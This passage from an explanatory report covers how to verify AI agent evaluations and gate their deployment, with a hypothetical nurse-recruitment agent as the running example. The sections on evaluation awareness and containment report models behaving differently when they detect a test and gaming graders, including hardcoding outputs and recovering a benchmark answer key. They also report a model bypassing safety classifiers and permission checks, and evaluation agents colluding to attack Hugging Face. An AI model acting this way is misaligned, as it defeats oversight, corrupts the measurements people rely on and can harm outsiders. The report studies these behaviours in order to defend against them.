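A bundle of separate proofs reveals the model's answers, which competitors could copy. It also lets outsiders look for problems the provider didn't measure, such as lower accuracy for one group of people. A single combined proof hides the answers and prevents this kind of check.

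South and colleagues tested the method on small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

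Every token a language model generates needs its own proof. Each proof takes 2,781 seconds, so the proofs for a 1,000-token answer would take 32 days to compute one after another, although a provider could compute them in parallel. South and colleagues suggest delivering the answer immediately and proving it afterwards, or proving only the answers that users challenge. Random challenges give some assurance about the remaining answers with much less computation.

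### Attestable Audits

Special hardware offers a guarantee that requires less computation but is less independent. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what runs there. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, and outsiders can check the signature. In *LAMINATOR*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) used enclaves to attest a model's accuracy, its fairness and the origin of single outputs. They chose hardware because cryptographic proofs were slow and each scheme covered only a narrow range of properties.

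Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, developed a protocol for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and the test data.
2. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that links the key to this software.
3. The provider and the auditor check the statement, then upload the model and the test in encrypted form. Neither sees the other's secret.
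4. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single overall result.
5. The hardware signs an attestation that links the result to digests of the model, the audit code and the test data. The attestation goes into a public log.
6. When the model is in service, another enclave compares its digest with the audited one and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

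The prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU). The model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to be compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit into memory. Schnabl and colleagues issued 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the price of an ordinary GPU, which produced 202 per second at $0.12. The paper gives an overhead of 21.7 times, but that ratio matches the run on an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from the missing GPU, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the price.

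The guarantee depends on the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, and a maker could in principle sign a false measurement. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that a verifier can choose which to trust. But a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the model or the test.

### Large models and agents with tools in 2026

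Newer hardware has removed most of the performance penalty of using enclaves. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured models with up to about 30 billion parameters on one GPU. Under load, the GPU processed 11.5% to 20.2% fewer requests in protected mode. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still reported that the lack of multi-GPU support limited model size. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so a protected model no longer has to fit on one GPU.

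Cryptographic proofs have improved even more, though they still require far more computation. In November 2026, Anthropic presented FlashProve, which proves outputs of the 400.7-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick without revealing its weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. By default, each proof covers one token following a text of up to 1,024 tokens.

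*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a competing system, covers whole answers. It proved the computation of a 32-billion-parameter model on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. That model is more than 100,000 times as large as the nanoGPT that South and colleagues used two years earlier. A sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. If each of the recruitment firm's 299 test cases fitted into one such sequence, proving them all would take about 33 hours. However, about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so for now Sable suits auditors of openly published models.

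Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point inference isn't exactly repeatable. The conversion changes the model's behaviour. In Solberg's tests, the converted and original models agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The recruitment firm would therefore have to test and deploy the whole-number version, since the original model's pass rate might not apply to it.

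Song's own design leaves the deployed model unchanged and allows for rounding differences. It also covers an agent's hidden prompts and tool calls, which makes it more relevant to the recruitment agent. To save time, it checks only random samples of the computation, and with its default settings a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

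Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return. A proof of inference could show that the model rejected a nurse after reading "licence expired", but not that the applicant database had returned those words. Tests are easier to cover than live operation because the firm could run the harness, the test database and the test mail server inside one enclave, and the attestation would then include all of them.

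The rented model would still be outside the firm's enclave, so the supplier would have to provide a separate attestation. Some suppliers are working towards this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, its software and the system prompt it has approved. Anthropic is researching similar technology, mainly to protect users' data and its own weights.

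### What an attestation leaves open

An attestation can be valid even if the test was bad. South and colleagues write that it is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The agent that returned empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks could have obtained a valid proof of its 38% score. Secrecy makes such faults harder to find, because outsiders can't examine the test cases. In Attestable Audits, users have to trust the auditor and the regulator to have chosen a good test. Like the firm's own logs, the public log would also have to include every attempt.

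The attested configuration may also differ from the one in use. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, partly addresses this. An enclave certifies the benchmark scores and digest of a secret weight file, and the server that later runs the model attests the digest of the weights it has loaded. A customer can then check that the two digests match. But they would still match if the recruitment agent had the same weights and a new prompt that told it to reject anyone with a gap in their CV.

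Attestable Audits also allows a provider to audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the first was derived from the second. The attestation does not prove that the two behave alike. In the prototype's runs, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed one on the GPU scored 58.9%. The recruitment firm would need an attestation for the full configuration it intends to sell, including the prompts, tools and permissions, and someone would have to compare the attested configuration with the running system at release.

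## Agents that recognise or exploit the test

An evaluation with a sound grader, enough runs and an authentic log can still mislead, because the agent can react to the test itself. It may infer that it is being tested and behave differently than it would for a customer. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. The agent may also earn the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or evaluation gaming. Unlike the accidental grader errors described earlier, gaming comes from the agent's search for a higher score.

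Both problems could affect the nursing test. Its applicants are invented, its mail server starts empty and its recruiter approves every request, so a capable model has reason to suspect a test. If the agent then reads each licence more carefully than it would at work, the pass rate will be too high. If the firm left the list of the 12 unlicensed nurses in a folder the agent can open, the agent could copy the list without reading any CVs.

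### How well models recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, mostly coding sessions and chats. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether somebody needed the output for a real task or wanted to assess the model. A transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to an evaluation.

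The main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model tested from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did best in its family.

These models were answering a direct question that an agent at work may never ask itself, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. That bound holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which probably differ from any one company's traffic.

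Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether it distinguishes tests from deployment without questioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models. For every model, the classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models use it.

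Signs of evaluation awareness appear much less often in an agent's text than in its internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the company's published report on the model's testing), breaks down the company's behavioural tests by turn. In 6.5% of turns only the activations suggested awareness, in 0.8% only the text did, and in 0.3% both did. A further 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. A reviewer who read only the text would have missed about 86% of the turns with clear signs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

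### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, Anthropic tries to count the cases in which recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects test awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

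cheema objects that the card gives almost no information on whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection matters for anyone using the audit as evidence. A 43% rate of trivial changes would be harmless, while a much lower rate of avoided violations could invalidate the result.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that measured how often models took a shortcut in an environment designed to tempt them into it, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

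peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment, and announcing a test is not the same as leaving the model to infer one. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task that nobody had built as a trap. Good behaviour in obvious traps was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Other research has found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Yet the same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because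 the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than in real use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no consequences there, or may deliberately underperform on a capability test. The recruitment firm therefore can't assume that recognition makes results look better or worse, and none of these measurements comes from recruitment.

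### Earning the score without doing the task

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the paper, code and data of published benchmarks in scientific programming and asked them to improve on the best result. Severe gaming occurred in five of the 12 pilot tasks. Agents reported results on a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose between models, changed the metric, or wrote the expected outputs into the program. Zhong and colleagues add that none of this requires bad intent, since many of the original repositories lacked a clear metric or a fixed split between training and test data.

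Stronger models can also find new ways to game a test. *Reward Hacking*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model produced two hacks Anthropic had not seen before. In a task that rewarded faster code, it moved the work outside the part the grader timed. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it.

An agent can also recognise a test and then exploit it. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts online. pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that eleven answers came from the benchmark's own materials, mostly through ordinary leaks in papers and blog posts. In two runs, however, the model inferred that it might be in an evaluation, worked out which one and recovered the answer key.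 Two runs hardly affect the overall score, but they show that hiding a benchmark's name does not keep its answers secret from an agent with internet access.

Models may learn to recognise or exploit tests during training, where they also work for a score. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source, gives figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5. In coding environments with a high risk of gaming, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% showed active exploitation. Because the rates come from high-risk environments, they are weak evidence about ordinary work. In most cases the awareness affected how the model presented its code, not the code itself.

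### The effect on a measured failure rate

deVadoss gives a formula for how much recognition can distort a test. Suppose the agent fails in a share p of real cases. It recognises a share d of the test cases, and its failures there fall by a fraction e. The measured failure rate is then:

d × p(1 − e) + (1 − d) × p = p(1 − d·e)

Suppose the recruitment agent makes the wrong eligibility decision on 6% of real applications, and the limit is 5%. The firm tests 400 cases and accepts at most 11 failures. An agent with an error rate of exactly 5% would pass this test at most 2.5% of the time. If the agent recognises half the cases as tests and makes 60% fewer errors on them, the measured error rate is 6% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 4.2%. The table applies deVadoss's results to the same numbers.

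| Share of test cases recognised | Measured failure rate | Chance that the agent wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| 75% | 3.3% | 33.0% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 74.3% |

Running more cases doesn't solve the problem. The measured rate drops below 5% once d × e exceeds one sixth, which in this example means the agent recognises about 28% of cases. Beyond that point, the agent would pass almost every time if the sample were large enough, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the lowered rate, not of the true one.

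The firm can't simply look up d and e. An AUROC does not give the share of cases an agent recognises. The drop from 34% to 7% in peralice's experiment would make e about 0.79, but that result applies to one model in one trap. The formula also assumes that the agent recognises easy and hard cases equally often. If it mainly recognises the cases designed to catch it out, where it would otherwise fail most, the measured rate falls further than the formula predicts.

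### A sealed audit of real traffic

An agent can't recognise test cases if the auditor draws them secretly from its real work. deVadoss proposes an audit on this principle, which would work as follows for the recruitment agent:

1. Before a period of use begins, an auditor randomly picks 400 positions among the next 20,000 applications.
2. The auditor publishes a commitment, such as a digest of the list combined with a long random value. This fixes the list without revealing it.
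3. The agent handles all 20,000 applications as usual.
4. Independent reviewers decide afterwards which of the 400 decisions were wrong.
5. The auditor reveals the list and the random value, so that anyone can check them against the commitment.

Nothing the agent can observe depends on which cases are in the sample, so it is as likely to fail on a sampled application as on any other, and the estimate is unbiased. If the agent suspects an audit, it can lower the estimate only by taking more care with all 20,000 applications, which would also lower its real failure rate. In the example above, the chance of a wrong pass stays at 0.2% however good the agent is at recognising artificial tests. The commitment also stops the auditor from swapping cases after seeing the outcomes.

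deVadoss would use the same sample to score whoever evaluated the agent earlier. An evaluator who had predicted a failure rate of 4.2% from laboratory tests would, on average, score worse than one who had predicted 6%.

The method requires independent reviewers, since a firm that controls their verdicts can corrupt the result whatever the sampling method. The reviewers' work must be hidden from the agent, because if they open sampled CVs in the applicant database while the agent is still deciding, the access records could reveal which CVs were sampled. Someone must also be able to establish the right answer afterwards, which is easier for a licence date than for a ranking of 28 qualified nurses.

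If the agent can find out when the audit ends, the audit's result holds only for the audited period. The agent's decisions can also change who applies. If nurses with foreign licences hear of rejections and stop applying, the next period's applications will differ from the audited ones. deVadoss leaves this problem open.

All the evidence for the method is synthetic. The pass rates come from calculations with assumed values of d and e, checked by simulation, and no language model was tested. deVadoss suggests a trial with a real software agent, in which researchers deliberately leak which cases belong to the sample and compare the results with those of a sealed audit.

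A sealed audit is difficult to use for conformity assessment mainly because it needs real traffic, which a provider seeking evidence before the first sale does not have. The audit also finds errors only after they have affected people. In the example, the agent would have made about 1,200 wrong decisions before the auditor reported.

A partial substitute is to run the agent on copies of live applications while recruiters make the actual decisions. This protects applicants, but the agent may notice that its emails never get replies. Tests can also be built from records of an older agent's work, but that agent's style may affect how real they look. Li and colleagues found this effect among judges even after a new model had rewritten up to the last nine messages of real conversations. CVs written by people avoid this problem, but an older agent's notes about them do not.

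### Held-out tasks, trajectory review and staged pilots

After their pilot, Zhong and colleagues rebuilt the tasks and split each evaluation into three stages. The working agent received only training and validation data. A second agent then ran the submitted program on test data that the first could not access, and a third audited the trajectory for gaming. Across 20 benchmarks and four agents, the auditors flagged no runs.

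A clean record could also mean that the auditors missed cheating. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had three other agents re-audit half the runs, and the verdicts matched. Auditors from three model families also caught every known case of cheating in the pilot. The combination of held-out data, repaired tasks and review appears to have worked, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

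The recruitment firm can adopt most of these measures cheaply. It should keep the answers from the agent and the test cases from its own developers, and have someone read the trajectories of passing runs as well as failing ones. However, held-out cases do little to stop the agent recognising the test, because a new invented CV may look as artificial as the old ones.

Trajectory review has a similar gap. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that reviewers miss reasoning that never appears in the text. Access to the model's internals can help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A firm that rents its model would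 have to ask the supplier to do this.

Staged pilots, in which a few users work with the agent under close monitoring before a wider release, give evidence from real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally, the model started other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, 299 independent test cases would have at most a 3% chance of showing even one. The figure includes only the cases that monitoring caught, and Anthropic's staff may use the model differently from its customers.

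A pilot of the recruitment agent could involve one employer and a few vacancies, with a recruiter deciding on each application before seeing the agent's answer. This would provide the first real traffic for a sealed audit while limiting the harm from mistakes. A later section covers whether the AI Act already applies to such a trial.

### Containing the evaluation itself

Tests can also harm outsiders, as the July 2026 incident at OpenAI showed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran a benchmark of hacking skills in which some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents assigned to those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing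 AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about this at the time. One lesson OpenAI drew was that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack should be independent of one another. The recruitment firm's test mail server should likewise have no route to real inboxes, and a separate monitor should watch outgoing traffic. The incident began with impossible tasks, which gives the firm another reason to run an automatic solver on every task first.

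## From test results to a deployment decision

A deployment gate is a rule, enforced by people or by software, that blocks release until specified evidence from tests, logs and pilots meets specified criteria. Without one, the recruitment firm's managers would argue about whether the results were good enough. A complete gate has seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | What can happen without it |
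|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the firm asserts about a named configuration | The tests have no definite statement to support |
| Operating limits | The tasks, data and actions the claim covers | An employer uses the agent for posts nobody tested |
| Criteria | Which results mean pass, fail or undecided | The firm moves the pass mark to fit the results |
| Evidence | Which reports, logs and attestations count | Nobody notices a missing record |
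| Decision-maker | Who decides and accepts the remaining risk | The team that built the agent approves it |
| Enforcement point | Where a refusal stops a release or an action | A failed check becomes one more line in a log |
| Expiry | When the approval ends | An old approval covers a changed agent |

A check enforces a requirement only if failing it stops whatever is being checked. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several settings of a gate on simulated customer-service tasks. In one setting, the software recorded the failed check and changed the database anyway. In another, the agent could redo its draft twice, but the last draft went through even if it still failed. Only the strictest setting blocked the change and ended the run.

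The decision-maker needs more than test results. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) requires three things: evidence that the technology works; permission under law, contract and company policy; and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one condition doesn't establish the others. For example, a deployer may have no lawful basis for using an agent to read nurses' CVs, even if the agent ranks the nurses perfectly.

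### Why the criteria come first

Suppose an agent is exactly at the failure limit on five independent measures and has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. If the firm chooses which measure decides deployment after seeing the results, it has a 23% chance of finding at least one pass (1 − 0.95⁵). If it commits in advance to requiring all five passes, the chance of a false pass is far below 5%.

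*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment on whether coding agents obey a file of written rules, shows how to make such a commitment. Before any results came in, the researchers registered the outcomes they would measure, the analysis code and three possible verdicts. An effect counted as supported if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero in the predicted direction, and as refuted if the interval lay inside a small range fixed beforehand. Anything else was inconclusive, and an effect with fewer than 20 observations received no verdict. However, the registration did not define what would make the rules file a "control". The recruitment firm would leave a similar gap if it promised not to reject "qualified" applicants but did not define the word.

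The undecided verdict matters because test results often fall close to the limit. Suppose the firm requires a pass rate of 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs. The observed rate is 90%, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so the true rate could be above or below 85%. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a method for testing agents with a gate that deploys the agent after a pass, blocks it after a failure and sends an inconclusive result to a person.

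### Averages and forbidden actions

An average lets a good result in one area make up for a bad one elsewhere. That is reasonable when the firm weighs speed against the tone of its letters, but no number of good rankings makes an unapproved rejection acceptable. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) therefore separates the two kinds of criteria:

Accept = (every mandatory condition holds) and (quality score ≥ threshold)

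The quality score counts only if the agent meets every mandatory condition. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for high-stakes uses of language models, similarly sets a minimum for each dimension and for the average.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) shows how an average can hide a low score in one area. Its index scores agents from 0 to 100 on tested behaviour, context, compliance and governance, then combines the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. One healthcare agent scored 52 for behaviour and 92, 92 and 93 for the rest, while a finance agent scored 96, 72, 75 and 79. Both received an overall score of 80 and the verdict "ready with caveats", but the healthcare agent failed a separate exam and the finance agent passed. An ordinary average would have ranked the healthcare agent higher, at 82.3 to 80.5.

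Bousetouane's index also has hard blocks, which cap the total below the release mark for reasons such as a prohibited use or missing compliance evidence. The study does not really test them, because all six blocked agents already scored below 57 and the cap changed none of the twelve totals. Bousetouane also works for the company behind the tool. The case for hard blocks rests on the firm's judgment that some actions are unacceptable, which needs no statistical support.

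*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate in regular use. Over four weeks, the gate tested a marketing assistant 38 times before launch, and a version had to pass on each of task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety and citation of sources. The gate rejected two versions that might have passed on an average score, because they cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them, even though they completed 100% of their tasks.

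Removing the safety criterion would not have changed any decision. The criterion required a 95% pass rate, and 34 of the 36 approved versions failed 2% to 4% of their safety tests. Maiorano had set several thresholds below the system's usual performance, such as 80% for citations when the usual figure was 88% to 95%. Such thresholds detect a sudden deterioration, but they don't show that the usual performance is good enough.

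### The operational envelope and the Trust Certificate

Tuan and Sanyal, whose method for deriving tests from regulations appeared earlier, also propose a gate for agents in regulated companies. It begins with an operational envelope, which defines the space in which the agent may work. For the recruitment agent, the envelope could look like this:

| Part of the envelope | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|
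| Permissions | Read CVs, change the eligibility and rank fields, send approved emails |
| Domain scope | Nursing vacancies |
| Safety properties | Never send a rejection before approval; never alter another vacancy |
| Governance rules | Licensing rules, discrimination law, data protection law |
| Autonomy level | Ranks alone; needs approval for each rejection |

The framework has four autonomy levels. At L0 the agent only suggests, and at L1 a person approves its plan. At L2 it acts within set limits and asks for help when unsure, and at L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards. The recruitment agent doesn't fit a single level, because it ranks on its own but needs approval for each rejection. Cuneo and colleagues avoid this problem by attaching the conditions to each action.

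The Trust Certificate is a signed record of the envelope, test scenarios, results, verdict and date. The signature covers one combination of code, model version and ontology version, so a change to any of them invalidates the certificate. The certificate also expires after a set time.

An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved. One that passes at least 80% but less than 95% gets a conditional verdict and needs sign-off by an authorised person, and one that passes less than 80% is rejected. The block would be built into the platform that starts agents, beneath the agent's own application code, so that a fault or shortcut in that code couldn't bypass it. It would apply in production but not in development.

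Most of this is still a design. Tuan and Sanyal describe the thresholds as illustrative, and no agent in their pilot reached 95%. A certificate would also require tests covering at least 95% of the applicable legal requirements, about twice the best coverage in the pilot.

### What a 95% pass rate leaves open

A pass rate counts every failure equally. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank's trial of an agent that screened new customers for money laundering. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with the United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If those were all the cases, the pass rate was 93%, and the gate would have returned a conditional verdict. A reviewer who looked only at the percentage could have approved an agent that failed to flag sanctioned people.

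A small test weakens the threshold further. The pilot's test sets had 30 scenarios each, so an agent could pass 29 and be approved. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14.9%. Even a true rate of 5% would mean 1,000 wrong decisions in 20,000 applications.

Rare severe failures are the hardest to catch by testing. Suppose the agent sends one applicant's medical details to another in one case out of 1,000. A test of 299 cases would miss this 74% of the time, and a single leak would lower the pass rate by only a third of a percentage point. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a leak. The firm would do better to withhold medical records from the agent and test that restriction. Cuneo and colleagues similarly recommend that, where feasible, something other than the agent enforce the most important prohibitions.

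### Gates that check files, readiness and failure rates

An agent can also be unsafe because someone tampered with its parts. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks signed claims about models, datasets and software packages before they enter a trusted environment. The claims cover where a file came from, how it was made, what scans found and which permissions it needs. Each signature covers the file's digest, so nobody can reuse it for a different file. The gate then allows, blocks or quarantines the file.

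In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If a trial in an isolated environment shows unexpected network connections, the gate can then block the model. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't establish how a model behaves. A licence-reading tool could have valid signatures and still misread expiry dates.

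An agent can fail when something it depends on changes, even if its own files are intact. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that staff in an aerospace company's legal department had built. Nobody there could say how they would notice if it stopped working, or whom to alert. Levy and Berger propose a readiness contract, a list of observable conditions such as "the source documents are reachable" and "the agent has a valid owner". If the evidence for a condition is missing, the verdict is "readiness unknown".

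An "unknown" verdict prevents a gap in the evidence from counting as a pass, but it could also be used to avoid failing an agent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore allows this verdict only if the gate was called incorrectly or if a reference file outside the agent's control is missing or unreadable. An empty result from the agent counts as a failure. For example, the gate should reject the recruitment agent's result if it contains no ranking, but return "unknown" if the list of correct licence dates has disappeared.

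A good score doesn't make up for incomplete records. The gate in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) first checks whether the records are complete and linked to one another, so two agents with identical scores can get different verdicts.

deVadoss puts the statistical side into a conformance claim. For the recruitment agent it might state that this exact configuration fails in fewer than 5% of cases, for a declared mix of applications, at 97.5% confidence. The claim also has a horizon, such as the next 20,000 applications, during which a monitor watches for a rise in failures. If the monitor raises an alarm, the configuration changes or the horizon ends, the fallback takes over, which here means that recruiters do the work themselves.

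A gate that counts only the agent's failures leaves out the cost of the fallback. In one of deVadoss's simulations, an agent's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 cases. The monitor detected the jump after 55 cases on average, and the fallback reduced total failures from about 220 to 41. But if handling a case by hand cost more than 0.19 times as much as a failure, switching to the fallback raised the total cost. A smaller jump to 8% set off the alarm in only 45% of simulations.

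| Gate | What it checks | Possible verdicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Signed claims about files | Allow, quarantine, block | A position paper without results |
| Levy and Berger | Whether the agent's dependencies and owner are in place | Ready, not ready, unknown | Six scenarios of their own, all judged as expected |
| Tuan and Sanyal | Pass rate on scenarios | Approved, conditional, rejected | A pilot of the scenarios, not of the gate |
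| deVadoss | Failure rate for a declared mix of cases | Certified or not; withdrawn later if conditions change | Simulations only |

The recruitment firm could combine a signature that shows which agent it tested, a readiness contract that shows the agent's environment is ready, and a conformance claim that covers the agent's failure rate.

### Repeated attempts and the error budget

A team whose agent fails at a gate usually changes the agent and tries again, and each new test adds another chance of a false pass. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is about 40%.

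An error budget fixes the total chance of a false pass in advance and divides it among the attempts. With a budget of 5%, the firm can allow 2.5% for the first attempt and 1.25% for the second, and halve the allowance for each later attempt. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts the firm makes. A smaller allowance requires a longer test. To show a failure rate below 1%, the firm needs 368 cases with no failures on the first attempt, 437 on the second and 505 on the third.

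If the test can't grow, halving eventually makes passing impossible. In deVadoss's simulations, each test had 400 cases, and hardly any good version passed after about the fifteenth attempt. deVadoss also tried alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as an account whose balance falls with each failed attempt and rises with each pass. With this method, 92% of good versions passed, and only about 3% of the approved versions were bad. But at least one bad version passed in 34% of the simulations. A regulator overseeing hundreds of systems might accept that, while an employer with one agent would probably prefer halving.

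The budget has to belong to the firm rather than the product. Otherwise the firm could rename the agent after two failures and start again with a full budget.

### What the person signing off needs to see

The people who approve a system often can't read the test results themselves. At the French bank BNP Paribas, engineers run the tests and managers decide. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers brought a summary slide to the review meeting, and nobody there could trace its numbers to the underlying tests. When one reviewer asked which tests had produced a score of 0.50, someone had to search a 209-line log. Sometimes the release documents could also no longer be traced to the test run they described.

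VERA is a dashboard where users can open each score to see the tests and model answers behind it, and each exported report names the evaluation run it came from. Ten employees answered six questions from the raw files and then six similar questions with the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. Everyone used the dashboard second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, not compliance managers, and none of the evaluation runs informed a real release decision. The study shows that users found facts more accurately with the dashboard, but not that they made better decisions.

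The dashboard also made some things harder to see. Only three people using it correctly counted the tests that had run, compared with seven using the raw files, because the dashboard groups tests by requirement. Its summary gauge scored four models between 58.9 and 67.0 out of 100, although none scored above 0.50 out of 1 for resistance to attacks. All four had perfect robustness scores, but these came from a simple substitute check. Quériaux and colleagues report that a reviewer once mistook a substitute check for a real measurement, and the dashboard now labels such checks.

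A sign-off page for the recruitment agent should therefore list every criterion separately, with the number of cases, the number of failures, any substitute or missing test, and a link to the run. Any overall score should come last.

### A gate for the recruitment agent

Before testing, the firm writes down the following gate for its first release.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | This configuration wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of qualified applicants for nursing posts |
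| Operating limits | The envelope above, at one employer |
| Mandatory criteria | No wrong rejection in 368 new applications in the employer's usual mix; no unapproved email and no change to another vacancy in any run; the mail service refuses all of 50 deliberate attempts to send without approval |
| Quality criterion | Recruiters accept the agent's top five for at least 45 of 50 test vacancies |
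| Evidence | A signed report and complete logs of every run, each registered before it started; if records are missing, the verdict is "unknown" and the release waits |
| Decision-maker | The head of compliance, who doesn't report to the product manager; a separate program recalculates the verdict from the logs |
| Enforcement points | The release system installs only approved configurations; the mail service sends a rejection only with an approval for that applicant and that text |
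| Expiry and fallback | 5,000 applications, six months or any change to the configuration, whichever comes first; recruiters then take over |
| Error budget | 5% in total, 2.5% of it for the first attempt |

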